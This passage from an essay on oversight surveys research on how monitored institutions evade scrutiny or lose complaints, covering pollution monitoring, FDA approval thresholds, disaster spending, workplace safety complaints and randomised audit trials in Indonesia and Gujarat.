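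After a monitoring site shut down, pollution rose on what had been its monitoring days and barely changed on the other five days of the cycle. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days without moving them to other days, which made the air slightly cleaner overall. The harm comes from the misleading record. If ground-level particle pollution also differs by 7 per cent between monitored and unmonitored days, a county that records 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, actually averages about 15.9. A county that exceeds the limit has to inspect its factories more often and require the cleanest available technology in new ones, which would reduce pollution every day.

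The best evidence of intent comes from public warnings. When local agencies expect bad air, they can declare an "Action Day" and ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they have some discretion over when to do so. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that agencies were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. The difference amounts to only about 100 warnings, but it is hard to explain unless some agencies were trying to lower the pollution measured on those days.

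Nobody has shown directly how factories became involved. Zou thinks they are unlikely to have coordinated on their own, since they rarely have last month's readings and local governments do. Large gaps were also more common in counties where makers of wood products employed an unusually large share of workers. These plants use only about 60 per cent of their capacity, so they can easily shift production by a day. Coal-fired power stations, by contrast, often run around the clock, and stopping one for a day would be expensive.

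The working paper *Disguised Pollution* reports that American coal plants emit more when the wind carries pollution away from monitors. When the wind is one standard deviation more favourable in this sense, the plants emit 0.8 per cent more sulphur dioxide and 0.4 per cent more nitrogen oxides. Cleaner power plants show no such pattern, so a general link between wind and electricity demand is an unlikely explanation.

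Some local governments may have switched off their air pollution monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors stopped sampling on days when the county had forecast bad air. They started with a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that officials were suspected of shutting down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. That monitor took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Mu and colleagues then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. Dirty air might also make equipment fail, but that should affect monitors everywhere. If the shutdowns were deliberate, they are a clear case of alarm suppression.

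More frequent checks seem to help. At sites that sampled every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. An unpredictable schedule would remove the advantage of knowing the dates. But sampling requires fieldwork and laboratory time, and Zou doubts that a local agency that knew the dates could keep them secret from polluters.

### Patients who never learn that a drug was delayed

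Harm can also stay hidden when no one is concealing it. Patients who become ill after taking an approved drug may suspect the drug and complain, but those who die while an effective drug is still in trials, or after the regulator has rejected it, usually can't know that it would have helped. In an oral history from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an interviewee recalls a 1974 hearing at which several of the agency's own reviewers complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or unsafe.

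A trial can mislead the regulator by making a useless drug look effective or an effective drug look useless. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of the first mistake. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance of that mistake would do the least total harm to patients. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method.

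In the model, a new drug is equally likely to be moderately effective or to be useless with side effects. The harm of approving a useless drug is 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 1 is death. The harm of rejecting an effective one is the severity of the disease under existing treatments, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and only 0.05 for prostate cancer. The regulator should approve the drug if the trial's result, measured in standard errors above zero, exceeds

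*d*/2 − ln(*r*)/*d*.

Here *r* is the harm of a wrong rejection divided by the harm of a wrong approval, and *d* is the average result that an effective drug would produce in a trial of that size. The usual threshold is 1.96. For pancreatic cancer, *r* is about 10 and *d* about 2.8, so the threshold is roughly 0.6. For prostate cancer, *r* is about 0.7 and *d* about 4.3, so the threshold is about 2.25.

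A useless drug for pancreatic cancer would pass the lower threshold about 28 per cent of the time. In the final version by Isakov and colleagues, this rate is 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, the best standard would let useless drugs pass more than 2.5 per cent of the time for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases studied, and less often for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer.

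The model also includes the harm to patients who wait while a trial runs. Each extra patient in each arm delays an effective drug, and Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm of that delay at 0.004 per cent of the harm of rejecting the drug. With 1,000 patients per arm, the delay therefore does as much harm as a 4 per cent chance of rejection. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients per arm, compared with 1,345 in a conventional design with a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effective drug.

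These results don't show that the FDA rejects good drugs to avoid complaints. We would expect an agency that cared only about visible victims to be too strict with every disease, but the usual standard is too lenient for some. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that trial designers borrowed it from other industries, chiefly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a product does much less harm than withholding an effective drug from a dying patient. The silence of those patients might help explain why the standard has lasted, but the calculation can't test that. Its figures also depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, if a new drug for pancreatic cancer is assumed to have a 60 per cent chance of being effective instead of 50, the best standard lets an ineffective drug pass 51 per cent of the time.

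Patients with deadly diseases can still complain as a group, even if none of them can identify the drug that would have saved them. At FDA public meetings, patients weighed risks and benefits noticeably differently from the agency. The agency also has faster review programmes for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that these programmes use a different statistical threshold. More recently, the FDA drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine new results with earlier evidence. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the draft's first approach to trial design is still calibration to the rate of false approvals.

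### Relief after a disaster, preparation before it

Neglecting flood defences harms nobody until there is a flood. If a serious flood has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, an official has only a 19 per cent chance of facing one during a four-year term. If she builds defences that work, voters may never notice the damage they prevented.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. In data from 1988 to 2004, doubling the relief paid before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point on average (Malhotra, 2012, *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*). Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, so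 a president who moved money from preparedness to relief could gain votes while increasing the damage from later disasters.

Politicians influence where the money goes, which could bias the results. If relief tends to reach places that are already moving towards the president's party, it will seem to win more votes than it does. The same bias should make preparedness spending look popular too, unless officials distribute the two kinds of money differently, so it doesn't easily explain why voters rewarded only relief.

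It is also unclear whether voters ignore preparedness because they care little about the future or because they do not know what the spending achieves. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study that supports the second explanation. In that study, people opposed preparedness because they had missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters. If that is right, publicising the damage that defences prevent might make them more popular, although the study concerned support for policies, not votes in a presidential election.

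According to Route Fifty, federal authorities spent only 3 per cent of their disaster money on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. That looks very low if each dollar prevents $15 of damage, though the return would probably fall as spending rose. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters' behaviour leads the government to spend too little. Their evidence of what voters reward is more direct than any evidence of what officials intend. Officials may have been responding to voters, or they may have underrated preparedness for the same reasons the public did. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a case in which voters began to notice preparedness and spending then changed.

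### Pollution just inside the border

Some victims notice the harm and know who caused it, but can't complain to anyone who controls the agent. People who live downwind of a power station in the next state have little influence over the state that oversees it, because they can't vote for the governor or legislature that allowed it. They can complain to their own state government, but it has little power over the plant.

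Monogan, Konisky and Woods (*Gone with the Wind*, 2017) mapped major air polluters in the United States and compared them with other industrial sites. The polluters were significantly more likely to be near a state's downwind border, and the pattern was stronger for plants with highly toxic emissions. The pattern was also more common in states that offered generous incentives to attract heavy industry, and less common in states with strong environmental programmes.

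Companies may have chosen sites near downwind state borders to avoid complaints. *Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017) reports that the pattern was stronger in states with many environmental organisations, which suggested to the researchers that businesses were avoiding local opposition. But the evidence of motive is circumstantial. Monogan told Vice, in *Why some of the worst polluters in America sit on state borders*, that the researchers had never found anyone saying that a plant should go somewhere so that its pollution would reach the next state.

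Geography might produce a similar map, because state borders often follow rivers and heavy industry needs water and transport. The comparison with other industrial sites removes some of this problem, but the most polluting plants may have needs that other sites don't. *Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026) made a narrower comparison, between American coal and natural-gas power plants, based on where they stood in relation to county and state borders and the prevailing wind. Developers had disproportionately put coal plants where less of the pollution would blow across the home county or state. Natural-gas plants, which pollute less, showed no such pattern.

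Gas plants also need cooling water and connections to the grid, so those needs can't easily explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because coal has to arrive by rail or barge, but this newer result still strengthens the case that developers or officials took the wind into account. It doesn't show whether they feared complaints from local residents, expected stricter local rules or wanted to protect their neighbours.

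*Downwind and Out* reports that 50 to 75 per cent of coal plants' emissions leave the state within 12 hours. Some counties that violate national air standards receive substantial pollution from plants in counties that officially comply, and the downwind counties have to deal with the violations. Careful siting makes this worse, but much of the pollution would cross a border wherever the plants stood. The harm remains because the state that could reduce it has little reason to.

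In 2001 China's central government ordered provinces to reduce water pollution. *Polluting thy neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) examined industry in counties along 24 major rivers from 1998 to 2008. The last county before a river leaves a province is a convenient place to pollute, because most of the waste flows into the next province. After 2001, these counties had up to 20 per cent more water-polluting activity than otherwise identical counties.

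Cai and colleagues made three comparisons at once: before and after the order, the last county and other counties, and industries that pollute water heavily and those that don't. General economic growth in the last counties should have raised both kinds of industry. The rivers and borders were there before 2001, so a good harbour or cheap land can't by itself explain why the change followed the order. Another policy that began at about the same time and favoured polluting industries in these counties could explain the change, which is still better evidence of deliberate displacement than the American maps.

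*The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, by Chen, Kahn and colleagues, found that polluting activity along the Yangtze moved upstream, where the rules were less strict, and the pollution then did more damage to people further down the river. Cai and colleagues found a shift downstream instead, but in both cases polluting activity grew where the pressure to reduce it was weaker. The firms on the Yangtze may have been looking for rules that were cheaper to comply with, without considering who would complain.

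The Yangtze rules also left some pollution uncorrected. They focused on chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of how much oxygen the waste in water uses up, so local officials had little reason to pay for cuts in more harmful pollutants, such as petroleum. Officials could meet the target without moving or hiding those pollutants, because those pollutants didn't count toward it.

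## Who complains, and how complaints are discouraged or lost

Zou could use satellites to find pollution that official monitors had missed, but satellites don't record unpaid overtime or unsafe scaffolds. Researchers who study such harms have to estimate how many victims didn't complain. Some survey victims. Others compare complaints with inspections that nobody requested, or with injuries that employers must report by law. For problems in public places, researchers can make the estimate from complaints alone, as long as several people report the same problem.

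### Estimating silence from repeated reports

New York's 311 service receives more than 3 million reports a year about problems such as potholes and fallen trees. If Queens sends in fewer reports of dangerous trees than Manhattan, it may have fewer dangerous trees, or its residents may be slower to report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that nobody can separate these explanations using only the first report of each problem, so their method uses duplicate reports.

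The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch is there. The speed at which further reports arrive then indicates how readily people nearby report such things. Liu and colleagues count the further reports until an inspector or repair crew deals with the problem, or until a fixed period has passed. In the simplest version, the reporting rate is

λ = (total further reports) / (total days of waiting after the first report),

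and the average delay before the first report is 1/λ.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported branches, and the city waits ten days after each first report, for a total of 1,000 days in each neighbourhood. During that time, people send 200 further reports in the first neighbourhood and 50 in the second. The reporting rates per branch are 0.2 and 0.05 a day, so the first report took 5 days on average in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. Some branches never reach the city's records because a neighbour clears them away. If that happens after ten days, the chance that nobody has reported the branch by then is e^(−10λ), where λ is the daily reporting rate per branch. This chance is 14 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 61 per cent in the second.

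Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They estimate that people take 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For illegal damage to a tree, the delays are about 16 days in Manhattan and 31 in Queens. The Queens delay is about twice as long in both cases because this calculation applies a single multiplier to each borough. When they compared smaller areas, they found that people in downtown Manhattan report problems three times as fast as people in parts of Queens.

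Whiter, richer and better-educated neighbourhoods reported faster, but each of these differences is small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population is associated with a reporting rate about 6 per cent higher. A threefold gap between neighbourhoods must also have other causes, such as population density, since more people walk past each tree in denser neighbourhoods.

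Tropical Storm Isaias made it possible to check the estimates because it hit the city on 4 August 2020, which is roughly when the trees came down. Across 30 groups of incidents sorted by predicted delay, the correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For single incidents it was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing kinds of problem or parts of the city than at estimating when a particular tree fell.

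It also depends on independent witnesses. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Even for street trees, their main model treats about two-thirds of incidents as able to produce only one report, for instance because someone wanted a tree outside their own house pruned. The estimated speeds come mostly from the remaining third.

Unprompted inspections avoid this difficulty. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) matched 9.6 million New York reports with about a million city inspections, leaving out inspections that complaints had triggered. For rats, they kept only the visits in which inspectors worked through an area block by block. Among neighbourhoods in the same condition, those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported more problems.

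Reports still contained some information, because more reports came from places in worse condition. But when Balachandar and colleagues predicted inspection results from both reports and past inspections, the predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the real results as predictions from reports alone. The inspections covered only five of the 139 kinds of problem, so for most kinds the city has nothing to compare its reports with. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) warns that an automated system that sorts complaints will inherit the same gaps unless someone corrects for them first.

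### Workers who say nothing

Reporting unpaid overtime is riskier than reporting a fallen tree, because the employee is complaining about someone who can dismiss her. American labour agencies nevertheless depend heavily on such complaints. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) reports that complaints prompted 78 per cent of inspections by the federal wage agency in 2004 and 19 per cent of those by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2006 and 2016. OSHA could inspect fewer than 1 per cent of the 8 million workplaces it regulated in 2016.

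Complaints are an unreliable guide to where an agency should send its few inspectors, because workers often don't complain where conditions are bad. Weil and Pyles compared complaints with violations in 2005 and found that violations predicted very little of the variation in complaints. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* also reports that, under both wage and safety law, complaint rates differ greatly between industries and compliance explains only a small part of the difference. In *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, Weil (2010) told the wage agency that workers in the industries with the most violations are often the most reluctant to complain. Many are immigrants, don't know their rights, or fear losing their jobs.

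*Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of American retail and food workers surveyed had experienced a violation. Only 26.5 per cent of those workers complained to anyone, mostly to their own managers, and 1.4 per cent complained to a state or federal agency.

Union members were eight times as likely to complain to the government. But eight times 1.4 per cent is only about 11 per cent, so an agency that relied on complaints would still miss most violations, even in a fully unionised industry.

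Surveys can be inaccurate too, because workers may misremember their hours or misunderstand the law. Their totals also depend on which violations they cover. The Shift Project's *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (2024) found that 91 per cent of service workers in California had experienced at least one violation in the past year. California law covers more than federal law does, and 58 per cent of the workers had missed paid rest breaks. The two surveys can't be compared directly, but by either estimate the true number of violations is many times what an agency could infer from its complaints.

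### The price of a journey

Small practical obstacles can also determine whose complaints go forward. In Chicago, a policy change altered how far some people had to travel to submit their sworn statements, which allowed Ba to link longer journeys to more unfinished complaints and more use of force by police. Both effects were larger for residents of non-white areas.

The journey was especially likely to deter people who had wanted help from the police. Ba estimates that making complaints more burdensome would lower the rate of upheld allegations that officers had failed to provide a service, and raise the rate for violations of constitutional rights. A city that makes complaining harder may therefore lose the complaints about neglect that, in Prendergast's model of policing, keep officers working.

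### Fewer complaints and more injuries

The best evidence that silence itself can cause harm comes from American immigration enforcement. Between 2008 and 2013, the federal government introduced Secure Communities, county by county. Under this programme, the immigration authorities received the fingerprints of anyone local police arrested and could begin deportation. OSHA had no part in this, but workers had reason to be wary of any government office. In 2005, immigration agents in Goldsboro, North Carolina, had posed as OSHA officials and called mostly Hispanic construction workers to a compulsory safety meeting, where they arrested those without papers.

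Grittner and Johnson compared complaints in agriculture, construction and manufacturing before and after each county joined the programme, and between industries with many and few Hispanic workers. A general change in a county's economy would affect all its industries, and a national change in one industry would affect it in every county. Neither can easily explain a change that appears only where the programme had started and many workers were Hispanic.

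The study measured harm by counting accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. Employers had to report these accidents, and OSHA had to inspect the site, whether or not anyone complained. Some employers may have hidden accidents, but if frightened workers made this easier, the true increase in injuries was larger than the measured one.

Secure Communities reduced complaints by at least 18 per cent in an industry with an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. On the same comparison, serious injuries rose by at least 16 per cent, and perhaps by as much as 30. Using the lower figures, complaints per serious injury fell by about 29 per cent (0.82/1.16 = 0.71). Few workforces are at either extreme, so the effect on a typical employer was smaller. An OSHA office that relied only on complaints would have concluded that these industries were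 becoming safer.

Two findings count against the possibility that workers had grown more careless or less experienced for other reasons. Grittner and Johnson found no sign that employers were replacing Hispanic workers with new recruits, and OSHA's inspectors found more safety violations where more of the workers were Hispanic. In workplaces with a union, which can help members complain anonymously, neither complaints nor injuries changed. This is hard to explain if the programme had made the work itself more dangerous, though unions also press employers on safety in other ways.

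In the later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), Grittner and Johnson conclude that employers most likely spent less on safety because their workers had become less willing to complain. Worksafe, a Californian campaign group, reports in its summary *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025) that minimum-wage violations also rose.

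The fear came from a different branch of government, so these employers did not have to silence anyone. They only had to notice that an inspection had become less likely. Alarm suppression can therefore increase harm even when the agent who benefits from it did nothing to cause it.

### Making it safer to complain

If fear of losing their jobs keeps workers quiet, they should complain more when being fired would hurt them less financially. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in American unemployment benefits. After an increase, workers filed more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

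The extra violations show that at least some of the new complaints were sound, but more inspections usually turn up more violations, so the new complaints could still have been less sound than the old ones. Checking this would require comparing the share of complaints that uncovered a violation before and after the increase.

Protection from dismissal also seems to reduce injuries. Most American employers can fire people for almost any reason, but many states have forbidden them to fire someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) found that injuries fell substantially where states adopted this rule. They attribute 14 per cent of the national decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the rule's spread. In an earlier draft, Johnson, Schwab and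 Koval (2022) reported that protections written into statutes helped only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them.

These two studies concern different protections, and neither abstract reports both complaints and injuries. But if greater security makes workers complain more and employers take more care, complaints can rise while harm falls, and an agency that judged the policy by the number of complaints would abolish it.

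### Bonuses for a clean record

Employers can also discourage reports with rewards. Suppose each member of a team of 20 will receive $100 if nobody reports an injury this quarter. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs his colleagues $1,900. The bonus may lead workers to take more care, or it may lead them to hide injuries. OSHA uses employers' injury records to decide where to inspect, so hiding injuries also makes an inspection less likely.

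The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) used a 2010 survey to estimate that 22 per cent of manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injury. It also estimated that 56 per cent tested workers for drugs and alcohol after an incident, which gives anyone who might fail the test a reason not to report an incident.

GAO's experts thought that both practices could discourage reporting, but research didn't confirm this. Only two studies had analysed the effect of incentive schemes on reporting, and neither found a relationship. The concern remains plausible, because two studies are too few to settle the matter and researchers also have difficulty finding injuries that nobody reports.

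OSHA acted on it anyway. The agency already barred employers with these bonuses from one of its programmes that exempt well-run workplaces from routine inspection. In September 2013 it extended the ban to another such programme, and in October 2015 it added a description of incentive schemes to its inspectors' manual. GAO then marked both of its recommendations as implemented, but its follow-up includes no figures on whether more workers reported their injuries.

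### Crimes that victims reported and police didn't record

A complaint can be lost even after the victim has noticed the harm, worked out whom to tell and reported it. In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police in England and Wales, compared what people had reported to the police with the crimes the police had recorded. It estimated that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 per cent for violent crimes and 26 per cent for sexual offences.

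Later inspections found that forces had improved and were recording more than 90 per cent of reported crimes. If police go from recording 81 per cent of reports to 90 per cent, recorded crime rises by 11 per cent even if victims report as many crimes as before, so someone who read only the published totals could mistake better recording for a rise in crime.

### Reasons to discount a complaint

Some complaints deserve little attention. For example, an employee in a dispute over something else may report a trivial breach to gain leverage. The federal Wage and Hour Division found no violation in 41 per cent of the complaint investigations it closed in 1998. By 2008 this share had fallen to 20 per cent, which the agency credited to staff who screened incoming complaints. The screening also reduced the number of registered complaints, which had fallen for four years running.

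Halving the share of fruitless investigations helps an agency with few investigators, but the 20 per cent figure covers only complaints that passed the screen. If staff also turned away workers who had explained a genuine problem badly, the figure would look just as good. GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2020) later concluded that the agency could enforce the law better if it tracked more complaint data.

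In 2016 Prendergast made the stronger argument that it can be rational for public agencies to ignore even credible complaints. One reason is already in his 2003 model, where ignoring a few justified complaints makes caseworkers less inclined to give in.

That reason is persuasive when clients want something the agency should often deny them. It applies less well to a farm worker who wants a guard on a machine, because the safety agency wants the same thing and his employers are the ones who might object. Ignoring his complaint would also weaken deterrence. In Grittner and Johnson's study, injuries rose once employers expected fewer complaints to reach an inspector. An agency known for setting complaints aside would give employers a similar reason to spend less on safety.

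Complaints are also better evidence than their critics sometimes imply. New Yorkers report hazardous trees much faster than harmless ones. Grittner and Johnson found that, overall, American industries and counties with more serious injuries had more complaints the following year. The relationship did not hold for a group with special reasons to be afraid, and an overseer who discounts all complaints equally does not correct for this difference.

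### Telling a quiet system from a silenced one

The most direct check is to track complaints alongside a harm that is recorded whether or not anyone complains, such as deaths or hospital admissions. If both fall, the system is probably getting safer. If complaints fall while injuries hold steady or rise, that suggests suppression, as it did under Secure Communities. The comparison has to be made separately for each group, because national totals for complaints and injuries can move together even when one group of workers stops complaining.

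Many harms leave no such record, so someone has to look for them. Weil advised the wage agency to prioritise industries whose workers are unlikely to come forward. This uses police-patrol oversight (active inspection) where fire-alarm oversight (waiting for complaints) fails. A fairly small number of inspections can be enough. If 5 per cent of the silent workplaces in an industry were breaking the law, the chance that 60 random inspections would all find no violations is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 per cent. Sixty clean inspections are therefore good evidence that violations are rare, provided that the inspectors would recognise a violation and employers don't know they are coming.

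An overseer can also make complaining easier in some places and see whether complaints rise. A shorter journey, an anonymous form or a union representative should make little difference where people have nothing to report. If complaints rise and investigators uphold as large a share as before, victims had been leaving real problems unreported. A sharp drop in that share means the old obstacle had mostly deterred weak complaints. The overseer can also compare unionised and non-unionised workplaces without changing anything, though they differ in more than workers' willingness to complain.

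For public problems, the city needs to keep duplicate reports, which a clerk might otherwise delete. Liu and colleagues suggest that New York's parks department use the estimated reporting delays to send inspectors to neighbourhoods that report slowly, and to rank problems by when they probably began instead of when somebody first called. The department was considering both changes.

None of these checks will catch complaints that the overseer's own staff have lost. To find those, someone outside the office has to sample the original calls and letters, including the ones staff screened out, and trace each to its outcome. The police inspectorate used this method to find crimes that were missing from the forces' own crime figures.

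## Randomised trials of audits and public complaint channels

The Los Angeles police got a new chief just as their complaint rules loosened, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide which villages or factories get the new oversight. If the trial includes enough of them, those with and without the new oversight should be alike on average in everything else. Any later difference in behaviour then comes from the oversight or from luck, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

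A trial can also reveal displacement if the researchers measure other harms in both groups, preferably with measurements that don't depend on complaints or on the auditors' own reports. For example, one economist had his team dig holes in several hundred roads to estimate how much material the builders had used.

### Certain audits of village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each of which was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. The people running a project could steal from it by claiming for more rock than they had laid, or by billing for the wages of unpaid volunteers. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit, but villages in randomly selected areas learned before building began that an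 audit was certain.

After the teams finished the roads, engineers dug ten small holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with the cost the village had reported. Some material always gets lost during construction, so he also built four short test roads to measure the loss.

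Missing spending averaged 27.7 per cent in villages without the certain audit and 19.2 per cent in villages with it. If audits made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The result is clearer when Olken includes related work such as culverts and retaining walls, which widens the gap to 9.1 percentage points. Aspects of quality that cost little, such as how firmly the team packed the surface, did not improve. The audits therefore seem to have reduced theft, and not just brought in better builders.

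Officials responded to the prospect of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, when most villages had not yet seen an auditor. Auditors had visited one village in each area during construction to show that the threat was real, but the effect was no larger in those villages than in the others.

About a fifth of the money still went missing, although every village expected an audit. The auditors found faults in 90 per cent of villages, but these were usually procedural, such as a missing receipt, and could not support a prosecution. Officials had more reason to fear embarrassment than prosecution, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken estimates that audits cut the share of spending that went missing to about 6 per cent in villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

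The audits also made relatives of village officials 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely, when the average household had a 30 per cent chance of such work. The auditors checked accounts and construction but not family ties, so officials seem to have shifted from theft to favouritism. They did not hire more people with many social connections, which they should also have done if they were hiring relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Relatives also held more of the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken treats this evidence as only suggestive.

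Even if the extra hiring of relatives was favouritism, it offset only a small part of the gain from audits. About 30 per cent of the people surveyed were related to a village official and 6 per cent to the project's head, so relatives gained roughly a tenth of all the jobs. Unskilled wages made up a fifth of road spending. If the extra relatives had done no work, the loss would have been about 2 per cent of spending, compared with the 8.5 percentage points the audits saved.

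### Invitations and comment forms

Olken tested fire-alarm oversight in the same villages. Each project received its money in three instalments, and after spending each one the team had to account for it at a public meeting. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most belonged to the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided whom to invite.

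In a third of the villages, chosen at random, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. In another third, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, which people could return to a sealed box. One of his staff read out a summary of the comments at the meeting. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, and villagers filled in about 140 forms per meeting.

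Neither change had a clear effect on missing spending. The estimated reductions range from 1.5 to about 3 points, all small enough to be due to chance. Villagers in both groups discussed corruption more often, but even with the comment forms, fewer than one meeting in twenty led to serious action, such as demanding the money back.

The overall figure combines a large fall in missing wages with no fall in missing materials. In villages with invitations alone, 18 per cent of wage spending went missing, compared with 37 per cent in villages with neither invitations nor forms. Villagers didn't seem to know more about stolen wages than about stolen rock, so the difference probably lay in their motives. A worker who exposes a false wage claim may get paid, whereas exposing missing gravel makes an enemy in return for a slightly better road that everyone shares. The effect on wages was also weaker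 where more of the workers came from other villages and so couldn't attend the meetings.

The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out, which Olken also randomised. When schoolchildren took them home, missing spending was 5 to 9 percentage points lower than in villages without forms or extra invitations, although some versions of this estimate are uncertain. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing spending did not fall, probably because the heads gave the forms to people who already supported the project.

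Villagers rated the projects 0.43 on average, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), when neighbourhood heads had distributed the forms and 0.39 when schools had. But missing spending was 28 per cent in the first group and 18 per cent in the second. An overseer who compared the groups by their comments would have wrongly judged the first to be more honest. This is unusually good evidence of alarm suppression because villages were randomly assigned to the two methods.

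### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

Patrols can also fail, because the inspector may prefer not to find anything. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Until researchers intervened, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of collecting and testing the required samples, so many auditors were presumably not taking them all.

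In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories, most of them textile plants. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements more closely.

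The colleges also repeated some measurements at factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the repeat measurements exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at factories that did not pay them, so the change did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

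Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water got no further treatment. Such factories averaged about 190, and the legal limit is 30, so a factory could make a cut this large and remain far above the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

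Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Accurate reports gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, because the regulator rarely punished small violations harshly. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

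Factories under the new system were becoming cleaner, but their audit readings were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so the reform looked like a failure in the audit reports.

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the same factories received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors were also more accurate at factories under the old system when the colleges had recently repeated one of their measurements there. They seem to have learned that someone might check their work.

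### More inspections, assigned at random

A second trial, run alongside the first, tested whether more inspections alone would improve compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled inspections at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These factories complied only slightly more often.

The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When it used its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. Penalties probably explain some of this difference, since a random visit will often find a moderate violation that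 the regulator wouldn't punish severely.

This complicates the case for police-patrol oversight, because a random sample is the best way to estimate the amount of harm but can be a poor way to reduce it. The regulator's targeting was also far from perfect, and the same study concludes that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An overseer could send most inspectors where it expects trouble and make a few random visits to find out what it is missing. Complaints could help with the targeting, as long as the overseer doesn't treat a lack of complaints as a reason not to inspect.

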